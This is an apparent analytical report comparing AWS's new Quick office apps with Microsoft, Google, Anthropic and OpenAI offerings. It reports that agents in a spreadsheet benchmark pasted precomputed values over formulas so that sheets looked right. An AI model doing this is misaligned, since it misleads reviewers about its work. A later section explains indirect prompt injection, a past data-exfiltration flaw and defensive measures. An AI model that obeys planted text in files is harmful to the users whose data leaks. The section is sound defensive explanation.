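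Copilot Cowork is for longer jobs that a user hands over whole. Microsoft introduced it in March 2026, the same month as a Microsoft 365 tier that costs $99 per user per month. Its Auto setting controls how it does each job. For a complex request, Cowork divides the work among several subagents that run at the same time, gives each the AI model best suited to its part, and combines the results. In Microsoft's example, Cowork researches a company's competitors in parallel and returns one brief. This should be faster than researching them one at a time, but a reviewer who finds a wrong figure may have more trouble tracing it.

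Cowork can also suggest tasks based on a user's email, meetings and Teams chats, such as preparing for the next day's call with a customer. Quick's desktop application had done something similar since April. Microsoft says that for US government customers, Cowork uses OpenAI models that run in a government version of Azure. AWS's FAQ gives less detail about the models in Quick.

Nadella presented another product, Copilot Workspaces, as the "multiplayer" form of Copilot. A workspace is a shared area for a team, its agents and its current files, where Copilot points out recent changes and unresolved questions. It can also save the team's preferences and recurring instructions. Microsoft developed Workspaces from the earlier Copilot Notebooks.

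Quick has counterparts to much of this, including Spaces for teams, which it had at launch, and a knowledge graph for context. Microsoft's Autopilot agent, shown at Ignite, keeps working in the background, as Quick's agents had done since June. Microsoft also announced a platform with more than 350 connectors to other companies' software, while Quick could connect to 1,000 applications in 2025. These totals are a poor guide to whether either assistant can connect to the programs a particular company uses.

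Microsoft had not released all of this to everyone. Autopilot, Workspaces and Copilot Code, which makes apps from a description, were available only through Frontier, its early access program. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 separate features in Microsoft's 59 announcements. It classed 76 as generally available, 51 of them for Azure and other technical platforms. Another eight were available at extra cost, and 109 were in preview or limited to Frontier. The other 22 were promises, 14 of them without a date.

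Office Watch, an independent site that has covered Microsoft's office software since 1996, concluded that "very little changes this week" for most Microsoft 365 users. It also complained that Microsoft rarely says which licence a new Copilot feature needs. Still, Office in Copilot was one of the features people could already use, whereas AWS had not yet opened Quick Docs even to preview customers.

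### The price of Copilot and the number of paying users

Copilot's list price is $30 per user per month, but most large buyers can negotiate a lower one. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, reported in July that many were receiving discounts of 20% to 40%, which would bring the price down to between $18 and $24.

Microsoft first published the number of paid seats, or user licences, in January 2026.

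| Announced | Paid Copilot seats | Share of 450 million business subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 15 million | 3.3% |
| April 2026 | 20 million | 4.4% |
| July 2026 | Over 30 million | About 7% |

The count leaves out consumer subscriptions, as Foley (2026) noted in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*. It also leaves out business subscribers who use Copilot Chat without a paid Copilot licence, so more people use some form of Copilot than the table suggests. But an employer can pay for a seat that its employee hardly uses.

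Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results* pointed out that the July figure meant less than 7% of business subscribers had a paid Copilot seat, which left "lots of room" for growth. It was also slow uptake for an AI assistant that Microsoft had built into Word and Excel, promoted heavily and already begun to discount.

Law (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes 30 Million Paid Seats*, stressed the growth in paid seats instead. Microsoft added about five million seats in the quarter before April and more than ten million in the next quarter, the sharpest rise since Copilot's launch. The discounts probably helped, but customers still had to pay something.

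Both views are accurate. The low share means most Microsoft 365 customers have not yet paid for an assistant for every employee, so AWS can still compete for that spending. But 30 million is already a large base, and Microsoft can sell to the other 420 million without asking them to change their files or programs.

Copilot would bring in $10.8 billion a year if all 30 million seats cost the full $30 a month, or about $6.5 billion if they were all discounted by 40%. Microsoft's total revenue was $90 billion in the quarter to June 2026 alone, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Earnings Up 18 Percent to $90 Billion*.

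Microsoft has also begun to charge for some AI work by usage. Customers buy credits, which agents consume as they work. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of Copilot customers using credits grew by more than 75% in the quarter to September. Without the starting number, the growth rate doesn't show how large this business is.

The change in billing weakens White's argument about Microsoft's "franchise to protect". If Microsoft also charges for what agents do, it can recover some of the income it loses when customers need fewer seats, or even earn more. Nadella told investors that charging for consumption on top of seats increases average revenue per user.

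### Google Workspace

Google, like Microsoft, owns office programs that people already use. In April 2026 it launched Workspace Intelligence, which added AI features to its office suite.

Google's Docs, Sheets and Slides have always run in the browser and let several people edit a file at once, which is how AWS wants people to use Quick. A company that dislikes emailing Word files back and forth could therefore have moved to Google years ago. Companies that did so have already accepted the drawbacks of leaving Microsoft's programs, but they have less reason than Word customers to want another online editor. AWS's case to them depends almost entirely on whether its agents are better.

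### Anthropic's spreadsheet and whiteboard

On 10 November, a week before Ignite, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, launched Claude Sheets and Claude Whiteboards in beta for customers on all its paid plans.

Anthropic's *Claude Whiteboards, Claude Sheets, and Claude Data* (2026) gives a reason close to Amazon's: people often had to move Claude's output to another program, where Claude could not follow later changes. Amazon says this problem of exporting and importing led it to build Quick Docs. Two AI suppliers described the same problem within three weeks, which makes it more believable that customers have it, although both were advertising a solution.

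A user can ask Claude Sheets for a hiring budget or a campaign tracker, and Claude builds a spreadsheet with tabs, formulas, formatting and drop-down lists. Colleagues can then edit it alongside Claude, which works directly in the cells and outlines each new edit to show what it changed.

Anthropic described Claude Sheets' functions as simple for now and told customers who needed all of Excel's features to export the file or use Claude for Excel, its extension for Microsoft's program. Customers can also continue their work in Airtable, Smartsheet and other partners' software. A finance team with a complicated model would have little reason to move it to Claude Sheets yet. The product seems better suited to small tables that people make for one project and share with a few colleagues.

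Claude Whiteboards is a shared board for brainstorming. At a meeting to review a finished project, for example, everyone can add notes, and Claude groups them by theme and drafts tasks for each person. A user can draw a box around part of the board and ask about it. Claude can also turn the board into a document or slides, or transfer it to whiteboard programs such as Miro and Lucid. CRN compared Claude Whiteboards to Microsoft Word, but it resembles Word only slightly and is closer to those programs.

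Claude Data was the most finished of the three. Anthropic launched it in October as Claude Dashboards, then renamed it and made it generally available on 10 November. Employees ask questions about company data in plain language and get charts. Because two people can define "revenue" differently and get different charts, a company's data team can certify the query that everyone should use. Charts based on that query carry a badge. Certified queries were still in beta.

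Anthropic is an awkward competitor for AWS because AWS sells its cloud customers access to Anthropic's models. Claude Data can also read from Amazon Redshift, AWS's service for storing and analysing large amounts of business data. A customer could therefore keep its data with AWS, run Claude through AWS and still choose Anthropic's spreadsheet over Quick Sheets. Anthropic also offers extensions for Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, so like AWS it works inside other companies' programs while building its own.

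### OpenAI's desktop agent

The OpenAI product closest to Quick's desktop application is an agent called Dots. TechSpot's *AWS Quick brings local AI processing and Office alternatives to HP PCs* (2026) groups it with Claude Duet and Meta Muse, which run or at least start on a user's computer but rely on cloud models for most of the computing. Such agents can make files on a PC easier to reach.

OpenAI therefore competes with Quick even for customers who do not want a new editor. An agent that can open and edit a Word file reduces the need for Quick Docs, as AWS's own Word extension does. However, the agent alone does not give colleagues a shared file where they can comment on and correct its work.

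The new products were at different stages when AWS made its announcement:

| Company | Product | Purpose | Status on 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Office in Copilot | Word, Excel and PowerPoint in the Copilot app | Generally available |
| Microsoft | Copilot Workspaces | Shared areas for teams and agents | Early access; wider release of some features due in December |
| Microsoft | Autopilot | An agent that works in the background | Early access |
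| Anthropic | Claude Sheets | Spreadsheets | Beta |
| Anthropic | Claude Whiteboards | Brainstorming | Beta |
| Anthropic | Claude Data | Charts and data analysis | Generally available, with some features in beta |
| AWS | Quick Docs | Documents | Preview due in December |
| AWS | Quick Sheets and Quick Slides | Spreadsheets and presentations | Previews due in January 2027 |

### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

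Five days before Ignite, many of Microsoft's customers lost access to their email. The outage began at 16:20 UTC on Thursday 12 November and lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Microsoft spent another 12 hours monitoring its systems and clearing delayed messages before it declared the incident over. Some customers were cut off for only part of the outage. A specialist in Microsoft's email systems reported losing service for nearly 18 hours in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026).

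CNA's *Microsoft 'deeply sorry' as outage triggers global chaos* (2026) reported that the Microsoft outage reached 74 countries. Exchange Online, the service behind Outlook email, was affected most, but Copilot, Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive also had problems. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) does not list Word, Excel or PowerPoint among the affected services, so people could probably still edit files stored on their own computers. They might not have been able to open files in SharePoint or ask Copilot about them.

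Microsoft traced the failure to a July update to its gateway servers, which pass users' requests to services such as Exchange. A defect in the update made tasks inside a busy server wait for one another until the server ran out of processing power and memory. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. Microsoft had run its load tests mainly on weaker machines and missed the defect, according to Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*.

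The defect did no visible harm for more than three months. Then, on 12 November, nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service, Teams traffic moved to the gateways that Exchange used, and North America reached its busiest time of day. Some servers stopped responding. Microsoft's systems automatically sent their traffic to healthy servers, which became overloaded and failed too. The failures peaked within two hours, with more than 80% of the servers unresponsive. Restarting them did not help at first, because all the waiting requests arrived at once.

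In its preliminary report, Microsoft blamed the missing capacity on an unrelated problem from the day before, but in its final report of 20 November it attributed the missing capacity to planned maintenance. It also described the three conditions together as within the normal range, which means its systems should have coped with them and would have done so without the defect.

Microsoft said it was "deeply sorry" and that neither a cyberattack nor AI had caused the outage. Nadella opened his Ignite keynote with the outage, telling customers "I know we have work to do". *Satya Nadella issues apology to customers in wake of Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Microsoft 365 had a similar outage on 31 August. According to IANS's *Microsoft outage* (2026), Nadella later told CNBC that Microsoft should have found the bug in testing and should have had better ways to stop a local failure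 from spreading.

The outage came at a convenient time for AWS to announce an alternative to Microsoft's software, but it is a weak argument for Quick Docs, Quick Sheets and Quick Slides. They do not replace Outlook or Exchange, which failed most seriously. AWS's alternative to those was WorkMail, which had stopped accepting new customers in April, so a company that adopted Quick Docs would still need email from another provider.

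A company that moved its documents to Quick would still depend on one supplier, AWS, for its files and the agents that edit them. Using both suites would spread the risk only if employees kept usable copies of important files in each, and the new products are meant to end that kind of duplication.

### Azure and AWS

Amazon and Microsoft are competing over cloud computing as well as office software. Azure's revenue is now 72% of AWS's, up from 58% two years ago, according to CNBC figures quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Unveils AI-powered Word Processing and Spreadsheet Apps to Challenge Microsoft* (2026). Azure's revenue passed $100 billion for the first time in the year to June 2026. Its growth then reached 48%, according to *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026).

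The change in the ratio means that Azure grew considerably faster than AWS, though both grew quickly. AWS's lead in dollars did not necessarily shrink. If AWS's revenue rose 50% over the two years, from 100 to 150, Azure's would have risen 86%, from 58 to 108, and AWS's lead would have stayed at 42.

Slashdot's summary presents the office applications as Amazon's response to this. That motive is plausible because an agent that edits documents uses computing power every time it works, and a company that keeps its files and agents with one cloud supplier has less reason to move its other systems elsewhere. Nadella made a similar argument in 2017, when he said customers with both Office 365 and Azure used far more of Azure. Slashdot's explanation does not come from Amazon, though. Amazon's Sivasubramanian gave CNBC a different but compatible reason for building Quick Docs, saying that Word was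 not the right tool for working with agents.

Copilot probably explains little of Azure's gain. Even at full price, Copilot's 30 million seats would bring in only about a tenth of Azure's annual revenue. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, also said in July that demand for its cloud services still exceeded supply, and the company earned money from new capacity as soon as it was ready.

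Owning a cloud gives AWS an advantage over some of its new competitors. In *AWS Expands Amazon Quick With AI-Native Apps* (Millward, 2026), Jukes of DXC says many suppliers offer only an "overlay", an assistant on top of other companies' systems, while Amazon also has "the layers underneath it". DXC is an AWS partner, but the distinction is fair between Amazon and Anthropic. It does not apply to Microsoft or Google, which have their own clouds and, unlike Amazon, office programs that hundreds of millions of people already use.

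## Quick Docs and Quick Slides: how people and agents edit one file

Quick Docs differs from Google Docs and Word in having an agent that works in the file much as a colleague would. Shared editing alone would give a company little reason to switch, since both rivals already offer it.

AWS's notice for Quick Docs, in Releasebot's *Amazon Release Notes* (2026), uses a launch plan as its example. A marketing lead has Quick write the first draft in her style, using her past work and business data, then she and her teammates edit it together. Anyone reviewing the plan can have Quick check its accuracy and propose edits, or give that job to a specialist agent, such as one for legal review.

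### One edit, from comment to decision

Suppose the plan gives 1 March as the launch date, and a colleague comments that the date has moved. The marketing lead replies to the comment, mentions Quick and asks it to correct the plan.

Quick first has to find the new date. Dotson writes that agents in a Quick Doc can access email, Slack and other company information. The agent might find a message in which the factory promises delivery on 15 March, but it might also find an older message with a date the factory has since abandoned. Choosing between the two matters more than anything that happens later in the editor.

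The agent's cursor then moves to the paragraph with the date, where colleagues can see it and avoid rewriting the same sentence. It proposes the new wording as a tracked change and replies in the comment thread. The lead compares the old sentence with the new one and accepts or rejects the change. According to AWS, each change shows who made it and where the information came from. A teammate who opens the plan a week later should therefore be able to tell that an agent wrote the sentence and took the date from the factory's message.

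It is less clear whether every edit by an agent has to wait for someone to approve it. Thakkar writes that agents "can" make tracked edits, and in its notice AWS describes Quick acting on a comment but doesn't specify that the result is a proposal. In the Word extension, whether edits are tracked depends on the request. One of AWS's sample prompts is to review a document "with Track Changes enabled", but another is to read all the comments and make the requested changes directly. Someone who uses the second prompt may get finished text with nothing to accept or reject. If Quick Docs allows both, a company that relies on review will have to tell its staff which kind of request to make.

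### Each person's own agent

Several people can work with Quick in the same file, and each brings different information. Thakkar's examples are a user's projects, conversations and previous decisions, some of which Quick keeps in its knowledge graph. Quick does not share one user's stored memories with other users, according to AWS's *AI and agent security in Amazon Quick*.

This is useful when colleagues know different things, but it can also make a document contradict itself. The marketing lead's agent has the factory's message. A colleague in finance, who never received it, might ask his agent to update the plan's budget table, and that agent might take the launch date from a project database that still lists 1 March. The plan would then have two launch dates, even though both agents had copied their sources correctly. The team could see from the source shown beside each change that the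 dates came from different records, and ask which was newer.

Quick can also imitate a person's writing, using a stored profile of their style and habits that AWS calls an engram. Administrators can prevent users from creating engrams. The imitation is convenient in email, but in a shared document it makes an agent's paragraph harder to distinguish from one the marketing lead wrote herself, so colleagues have to rely on the change record to know which is which.

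The same record is meant to keep Quick from repeating rejected recommendations. If the lead has turned down a suggestion to cut the introduction, she should not have to turn it down again at every review. But a rejected idea could become a good one if circumstances change, and Thakkar does not explain when Quick would raise it again.

A separate label for the agent matters because a company's other systems may not have one. When a user asks Quick to do something in another program, Quick signs in with her credentials and acts as her, so that program may record her name for the agent's action. Quick Docs can avoid this confusion within its own files. But when a person accepts an agent's change, the agent wrote it and the person approved it, and in its notice AWS mentions only who made the change. In a contract dispute, the name of the person who approved the wording would probably matter more.

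Administrators can also keep two sets of logs for Quick as a whole. One records who did what, and the other records users' requests and Quick's replies. The second set leaves out the contents of the documents Quick retrieved, so an investigator could read the lead's request and Quick's reply but would still need the factory's original message to check whether Quick had interpreted it correctly.

### One person's email in a file that others read

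When a company connects Google Drive, Quick keeps a copy of each file's permissions and uses it to narrow each user's search. Since April 2026, it has also checked the user's current rights with Google before answering, according to AWS's *Amazon Quick now supports document-level access controls for Google Drive knowledge bases* (2026). The second check covers cases where the copy is out of date, such as when an employee lost access to a folder that morning. If Quick cannot determine the permissions, it returns no documents.

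However, Quick applies these document-level checks only to collections of files that the company created with the feature turned on. Nobody can turn it on afterwards, so a company that skipped the setting has to build the collection again.

These rules keep the person who asks from seeing information they don't have access to, but they don't keep that person's own information from other readers of a shared file. Suppose a customer emails a sales lead in confidence that it will close a factory and therefore wants a shorter contract. The sales lead asks her agent to update the account plan, which twelve colleagues can open. The agent can use her email because she can read it, and it writes a paragraph that mentions the closure. Her colleagues can now read about the closure, even though Quick has respected every permission on her mailbox.

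Tracked changes may not prevent this. In Word, anyone who can open a file can normally see the proposed edits in it. If Quick Docs works the same way, the twelve colleagues could read about the factory before the sales lead decided whether to accept the paragraph, and rejecting it would come too late. AWS has not explained who can see a proposed edit before it is accepted or rejected.

AWS also hasn't explained what the source label shows to other people. A label with an email's sender and subject could reveal something by itself. If colleagues can see the label but can't open the email, they know the agent had some evidence but can't check it. Only the sales lead could then review the change properly. Until AWS settles these points, it is safer to ask Quick about confidential messages in a private chat and write the paragraph for the shared file by hand, though this gives up much of the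 convenience of having the agent in the document.

In September AWS connected Quick to Microsoft Purview's data loss prevention, which companies use to stop sensitive information from going where it should not. It also let administrators set permissions for individual users (AWS's *Amazon Quick adds always-on agents, a sharper feed, and enterprise controls* (2026)). Both could help, although AWS announced them before Quick Docs existed as a product. Data loss prevention software is also generally better at recognising credit card numbers than sensitive information in ordinary sentences, such as a remark that a factory may close.

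### Suggestions that nobody requested

Thakkar writes that Quick can also, without being asked, flag a teammate's comment, a client's email or breaking news that affects a draft, and propose an edit. In his example, a company's leaders approve new discount rates in a meeting, and Quick suggests updating the finance team's forecast to match.

AWS announced this proactive assistance as a separate preview on 30 November, and administrators have to request access. It covers email, meetings, chats, documents, dashboards and news, and users do not have to set anything up. In AWS's example, when someone posts new prices, Quick can revise a proposal that the user has promised her team. It sends a notification to her phone if the matter is urgent, and less urgent items stay in its feed of updates.

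The discount example is harder than it looks because the leaders might discuss three rates, lean towards one and then adopt another on condition that the legal department agrees. An agent has to identify both the decision and the condition. The finance employee who reviews the suggestion may not have attended the meeting. She would see a plausible percentage in the right cell and could catch a mistake only by checking the meeting record or asking someone who was there.

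AWS promises that Quick will show its sources, stay within the company's existing permissions and send nothing without the user's approval. The approval requirement should keep a wrong price from going straight to a customer, but it offers less protection in a shared file. If Quick revises a proposal that colleagues already have open, they may read and use the new price even though nobody has sent anything.

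The number of suggestions will matter too, because someone who finds thirty waiting will probably look at each one less carefully than someone who finds three. Since September, scheduled and monitoring agents have run in AWS's cloud, so they keep producing results when the user's laptop is closed. People will need tools like the ones AWS added in the same release: filters for the feed, a way to catch up on missed items and a daily briefing that refreshes three times a day.

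### What is known of Quick Slides

AWS has said less about Quick Slides than about the other two applications. Thakkar's general account covers all three, so a presentation should have the agent's cursor, comments, tracked edits and links to company data. His only slide example, the sales lead's paragraph, is a change of wording, and so is the headline in the demonstration frames that GeekRadar described.

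A slide's layout is harder to edit than its wording. A longer headline may run into the chart below it, and a new number may require a different chart scale. It is simple to show a reviewer the old and new versions of a sentence, but a moved picture or rearranged diagram is harder to mark up. AWS has not shown how Quick Slides would present such a change for someone to accept or reject.

Quick's older features suggest what the agent might be able to do. Quick can make presentations in the chat and has a preview feature that produces charts, infographics and other images for them, according to AWS. AWS suggests using the PowerPoint extension for sales proposals and marketing presentations. Quick Slides probably uses some of the same technology, but it is unknown whether it will handle speaker notes, animation or a company's existing templates.

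Confidential information is a greater risk in a presentation than in most documents because people often make slides to show to outsiders. A salesperson may show a customer a deck that draws on internal messages about that customer. The presenter has to check the slides for confidential information as well as mistakes.

### How much can reviewers catch?

The safety of shared editing depends mostly on the person who accepts or rejects the changes. AWS's notice for Quick Docs has no data on how many errors reviewers miss or how long they take, and customers could not measure either before they had access to the preview.

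AWS already tells users of its existing products to review the AI's work. On its page for the Word extension, it advises them to check responses, and in the guide to an earlier version, it warns more strongly that AI "can make mistakes and perform inaccurate actions" in a document. The extension edits a file by writing a small program and running it inside Word, so it can delete the wrong table as well as get a fact wrong.

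Tracked changes show a reviewer what the agent altered, but not what it should have altered and missed. Suppose Quick corrects the launch date on page 1 but leaves a press schedule on page 4 that counts back from the old date, 1 March. Nothing on page 4 is marked, so a reviewer who checks only the marked changes will approve an inconsistent plan. To find the problem, she has to read the whole document, even though tracked changes seem to save her that work.

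Small error rates also add up. Suppose an agent makes ten edits to a document, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one mistake is about 40%. If a reviewer catches four out of five mistakes, the chance that any survives falls to just under 10%, but a department that produced 200 such documents a month would still send out about 19 with an error. These rates are invented for illustration, and the real ones could be much better or worse.

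The time saved depends on how many people check the agent's edits. If each of the ten edits would have taken four minutes by hand, the agent saves 40 minutes of work. Checking each edit against its source might take two minutes, which reduces the saving to 20 minutes. But if three colleagues each make the same checks, they spend an hour in total. The team then loses 20 minutes, though the marketing lead, who would have done the writing, still feels that she has saved time.

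Good source labels could change this result. If clicking a label took the reviewer straight to the right line of the factory's message, and each check took 30 seconds, the three colleagues would need only 15 minutes in total and the team would save 25 minutes. Since September, Quick has included citations in its answers so that users can check them against the source, and Quick Docs appears to do the same for edits. The potential time saving supports GeekRadar's preference for source notes over the visible cursor, provided that reviewers can open the sources.

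AWS also proposes that agents do some of the reviewing. This could work well for the press schedule on page 4, since software can compare dates without fatigue. Agent review is a weaker check on facts, because a reviewing agent that found the same outdated message as the first agent would confirm the wrong date. The second approval might then make people more confident in that date.

Customers with access to the preview could measure much of this themselves. They could take documents whose right answers they know, mix some wrong edits in with the agent's good ones, and record how many of the wrong ones their staff accept and how long the review takes. It would be best not to tell reviewers how many errors to expect, since people search harder when they know there is something to find.

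### When the text in a file misleads the agent

The mistakes described so far are accidents, but someone can also mislead an agent deliberately by writing text for it to read. A language model receives both the user's request and the contents of a file as text, so it may treat a sentence in the file as an instruction. Security specialists call this attack indirect prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the assistant and only has to get the text into something it will read, which could be an email from a stranger or a document from a supplier.

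Amazon has already had to fix a problem of this kind in Amazon Q Business, another office assistant. In 2024, while Q Business was in preview, a security researcher found that untrusted content could cause it to expose a user's data, and Amazon quickly corrected the flaw after he reported it (Embrace The Red's *AWS Fixes Data Exfiltration Attack Angle in Amazon Q for Business*). Quick later took over features from Q Business (Constellation Research's *AWS launches Amazon Quick Suite, aims to automate business workflows*). This doesn't mean Quick has the same flaw, but it shows that the risk is real for assistants of this kind.

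According to AWS's security documentation, an assistant must be able to both read content from outside the company's control and take an action with consequences to cause harm. Removing or limiting either ability reduces the danger. Guidance that three AWS security specialists helped to write has a similar rule with three parts: access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The risk is concentrated where one agent has all three, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*.

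An agent in Quick Docs could easily have all three. It can draw on the company's records and a user's email, including messages from strangers, and Quick's connectors let it act in other programs. Tracked changes protect only the document. If misleading text caused the agent to send information elsewhere, for example in a web search, the tracked changes would not show it. AWS lists web searches among the ways information can leave Quick.

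AWS describes several protections for Quick in its security documentation and in *AI guardrails in Amazon Quick*. Both documents cover the assistant as a whole, so the details may differ in Quick Docs.

| Protection | What it does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User permissions | Limit Quick to data and actions open to the person who has signed in | A misled agent can still misuse anything that person can reach |
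| Screening | Checks users' requests for harmful content and attempts to manipulate the model | Misleading text may be in a file instead of the request |
| Instructions to the model | Tell it to resist attempts to override its safety settings | The model may not follow them |
| Approval settings in the desktop application | Can make Quick ask before every operation | Users can choose full access, which turns the questions off |
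| Logs | Record actions and conversations | Help only after something has happened |

The permissions are the strongest of these protections because they work even when the model has been misled. The instructions are the weakest, as the headline of the Help Net Security article suggests. An instruction to ignore misleading text relies on the same model that the text could mislead.

AWS acknowledges that Quick has "no universal human review requirement". In the web version, an action runs as soon as the user requests it. Automated workflows run unattended, and because they use the service's own credentials, they may have access to more than the employee who set them up does. A workflow pauses for approval only if the company has added that step. The company can also block new AI features until an administrator allows them.

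Much of the responsibility therefore stays with the customer, and AWS tells companies that its safeguards do not replace careful choices about permissions, agents and data sources. A team that uses Quick Docs to review contracts from other firms would probably do best with an agent that can read and comment on the contract but has no access to email, web search or the company's other records. That agent would be less helpful than the one in Amazon's examples because it could not look up what a customer wrote last week.

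## Quick Sheets: the calculation engine and live data

An agent's edits to a spreadsheet are harder to check than its edits to a document because one changed cell can alter figures on sheets the reviewer never opens. The calculation engine works out those further changes. Thakkar describes the one in Quick Sheets as an "in-memory columnar engine" that supports pivot tables and more than 500 functions. AWS reportedly wrote it in Rust, a programming language that produces fast programs and prevents many memory errors.

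Excel also has about 500 functions, depending on whether one counts the old versions kept for compatibility, so Quick Sheets probably covers most everyday formulas. The count does not show which functions are missing, or whether the ones included give the same answers as Excel's. In Excel, AVERAGE ignores empty cells, so the average of 10, 20 and an empty cell is 15, but an engine that treated the empty cell as zero would return 10. A company that moves an old workbook to Quick Sheets should therefore compare the results with Excel's as well as check that the formulas work.

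### How a change spreads through a sheet

A spreadsheet engine uses a dependency graph to record which cells each formula reads. The three-year renewal in the earlier sales forecast, with an invented 2% commission, is a small example.

| Cell | Contents | With a one-year term | With a three-year term |
|---|---|---|---|
| B2 | Annual price | $384,000 | $384,000 |
| B3 | Term in years | 1 | 3 |
| B4 | Contract value (B2 × B3) | $384,000 | $1,152,000 |
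| B5 | Commission (2% of B4) | $7,680 | $23,040 |
| B6 | Quarterly income (B2 ÷ 4) | $96,000 | $96,000 |

When someone changes the term in B3, the engine recalculates B4, which depends on B3, and then B5, which depends on B4. It has to update B4 first because otherwise the commission would be based on the old contract value and stay at $7,680. It doesn't recalculate B6 because quarterly income does not depend on the term. In a workbook with a hundred thousand formulas, skipping the unaffected ones can avoid most of the calculation.

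This method fails if the links form a loop. In a model of a company's debt, for example, the interest reduces the cash available to repay the loan, and the size of the loan determines the interest. Neither can be calculated first, so the engine has to report an error or repeat the calculation until the figures stop changing.

An agent can also damage the graph without producing a wrong number. If it replaces the formula in B4 with 1,152,000, the sheet looks correct, but B4 will not change when somebody later corrects the term to two years. *MBABench* (2026), which tests AI agents on building finance spreadsheets, found agents doing this. The typed-in values were usually right, which suggests that the agents had calculated them elsewhere and copied them in. A tracked change that showed only the old and new values would hide the problem, so reviewers need to see the formulas too.

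### Storing a table by column

"In-memory" means that the engine keeps its working data in the computer's main memory, which is much faster to read than a disk. "Columnar" means that it stores each column's values together, whereas many programs store each row's values together.

Suppose a table has a million rows, each with 20 fields of eight bytes. To sum one column, a columnar engine reads only that column, which is 8 MB, while an engine that reads whole rows reads all 160 MB. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of Quick Sheets. In practice the gap is often smaller, because a row-based engine can skip part of each row.

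At an assumed reading speed of 20 GB per second, a single sum takes the columnar engine 0.4 milliseconds and the other 8, a difference too small to notice. With 31 million rows and fifty such formulas, the columnar engine would need about 0.6 seconds and the other more than 12. Pivot tables benefit in the same way, since a table of sales by region needs only two of the 20 columns. Adding a row is slower because the engine has to write to 20 places, so the design suits analysing large tables better than keeping a short list of tasks.

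Row Zero, a startup that sells a cloud spreadsheet, tests its software on a workbook with 31 million rows of public data from New York hospitals. The workbook counts admissions, adds up charges, and builds a pivot table and a chart, and it recalculates all of these when the data refreshes each day. There is no standard speed benchmark for spreadsheets, so Row Zero had to make its own test, and customers who want to compare Quick Sheets with Excel will have to do the same.

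AWS is one of Row Zero's customers. Row Zero writes that AWS had thousands of dashboards in 2024, but employees still exported the data and finished their work in spreadsheets. Ordinary spreadsheets were limited to about a million rows and by the memory of the employees' laptops. Row Zero is a supplier describing a satisfied customer, but these limits are a believable reason for AWS to want a fast engine that runs in the cloud. It is unclear how many rows Quick Sheets will hold.

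### From a closed deal to the finance forecast

In AWS's main example of live data, the sales department closes a deal and a spreadsheet in finance changes. Suppose the forecast lists a $250,000 deal with a 60% chance of closing, and so counts it as $150,000. The customer then signs, and a salesperson marks the deal as won in the CRM software.

Quick reads the CRM through a connector, so it can find the new status and look for the forecast cells that depend on it. According to Millward, it then suggests the update, with a link to its source. A finance employee can check the suggestion against the linked CRM entry and accept or reject the change in the sheet. If she accepts it, the engine recalculates the totals.

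The forecast should rise from $150,000 to the deal's full $250,000. But if Quick added the signed deal as a new row and left the old one in place, the forecast would count $400,000 for it. Checking the link to the source would not reveal the mistake, because the CRM does show a signed deal for $250,000, so the reviewer would have to notice the old row.

The CRM entry could also be wrong. If the salesperson typed the value of a three-year contract into the field for annual income, a reviewer who followed the link would find the same wrong figure. Even if the amount is right, the date could be misleading. If a customer signs in December for a service that starts in March, a finance team would normally count the income from March, but an agent might use the signing date.

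A reviewer who approves a change to one cell also approves the resulting changes to everything that depends on it, possibly including a chart in a presentation. Listing the largest of those changes in the suggestion would help, because a reviewer would more easily notice an annual total rising by $250,000 instead of $100,000 than an extra row. AWS has not said whether suggestions will include such a list.

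Requiring approval can also delay updates to live data. If the finance employee is away for a week, the forecast stays out of date, and a colleague who opens it may trust it more because it is connected to the CRM. Thakkar writes that the agent keeps connected data "up to date as the numbers change", which does not make clear whether figures linked directly to a database also wait for approval. Some figures should not update at all. For example, a third-quarter report should keep the numbers the company had when it closed its books, even if someone corrects a sales record in November.

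### An engine written by agents

A handful of Amazon employees reportedly built the engine, with AI agents writing its core. This fits GeekWire's reporting on other AWS teams. One engineer used agents to build and ship a notification feature for Kiro in a day and a half, instead of the estimated four weeks. Another team released its product three months after starting, and under AWS's old procedures the planning documents alone could have taken that long.

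Developers elsewhere have had agents write a database engine, which, like a spreadsheet, stores tables and calculates from them. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes an experiment at Cursor, a maker of coding tools, in which large groups of agents built the SQLite engine from scratch. Better coordination among the agents gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

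Rust is a reasonable choice for this kind of work too. The programmer Max Woolf found that, given suitable constraints, agents could write Rust code that ran 2 to 20 times faster than the best existing software, depending on the field. In an earlier experiment without such constraints, described in Woolf (2026), *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries*, he kept asking a model to "write better code", which made the program faster but also added many useless features.

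A calculation engine is unusually easy for agents to check because most spreadsheet functions have a known right answer. An agent can write a function, run it on thousands of examples, compare the results with Excel's and try again. AWS's experience therefore suggests that a few people with agents can now build the core of a commercial product when they can check the output automatically. It is weaker evidence about software whose quality is a matter of judgement. It also doesn't show how much time the employees spent writing specifications and correcting the agents' code.

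AWS has not published its tests of the engine. If agents wrote both the functions and the tests, the same misunderstanding could appear in both, and a function that counted empty cells as zeros would pass. Comparing results with Excel's would catch that mistake, but it would be less useful for finding faults that appear only when several things happen at once. For example, if two people and an agent edit related cells while new figures arrive from a database, the sheet could show an old total even though every function passes its own test.

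At the same conference, AWS announced tools for this general problem, which use mathematical methods to find bugs in code that agents write (Wheatley, 2026, *At re:Invent, AWS accelerates agentic coding with mathematical bug-hunting tools*). It isn't yet clear whether AWS used them on Quick Sheets.

### How well agents work in spreadsheets

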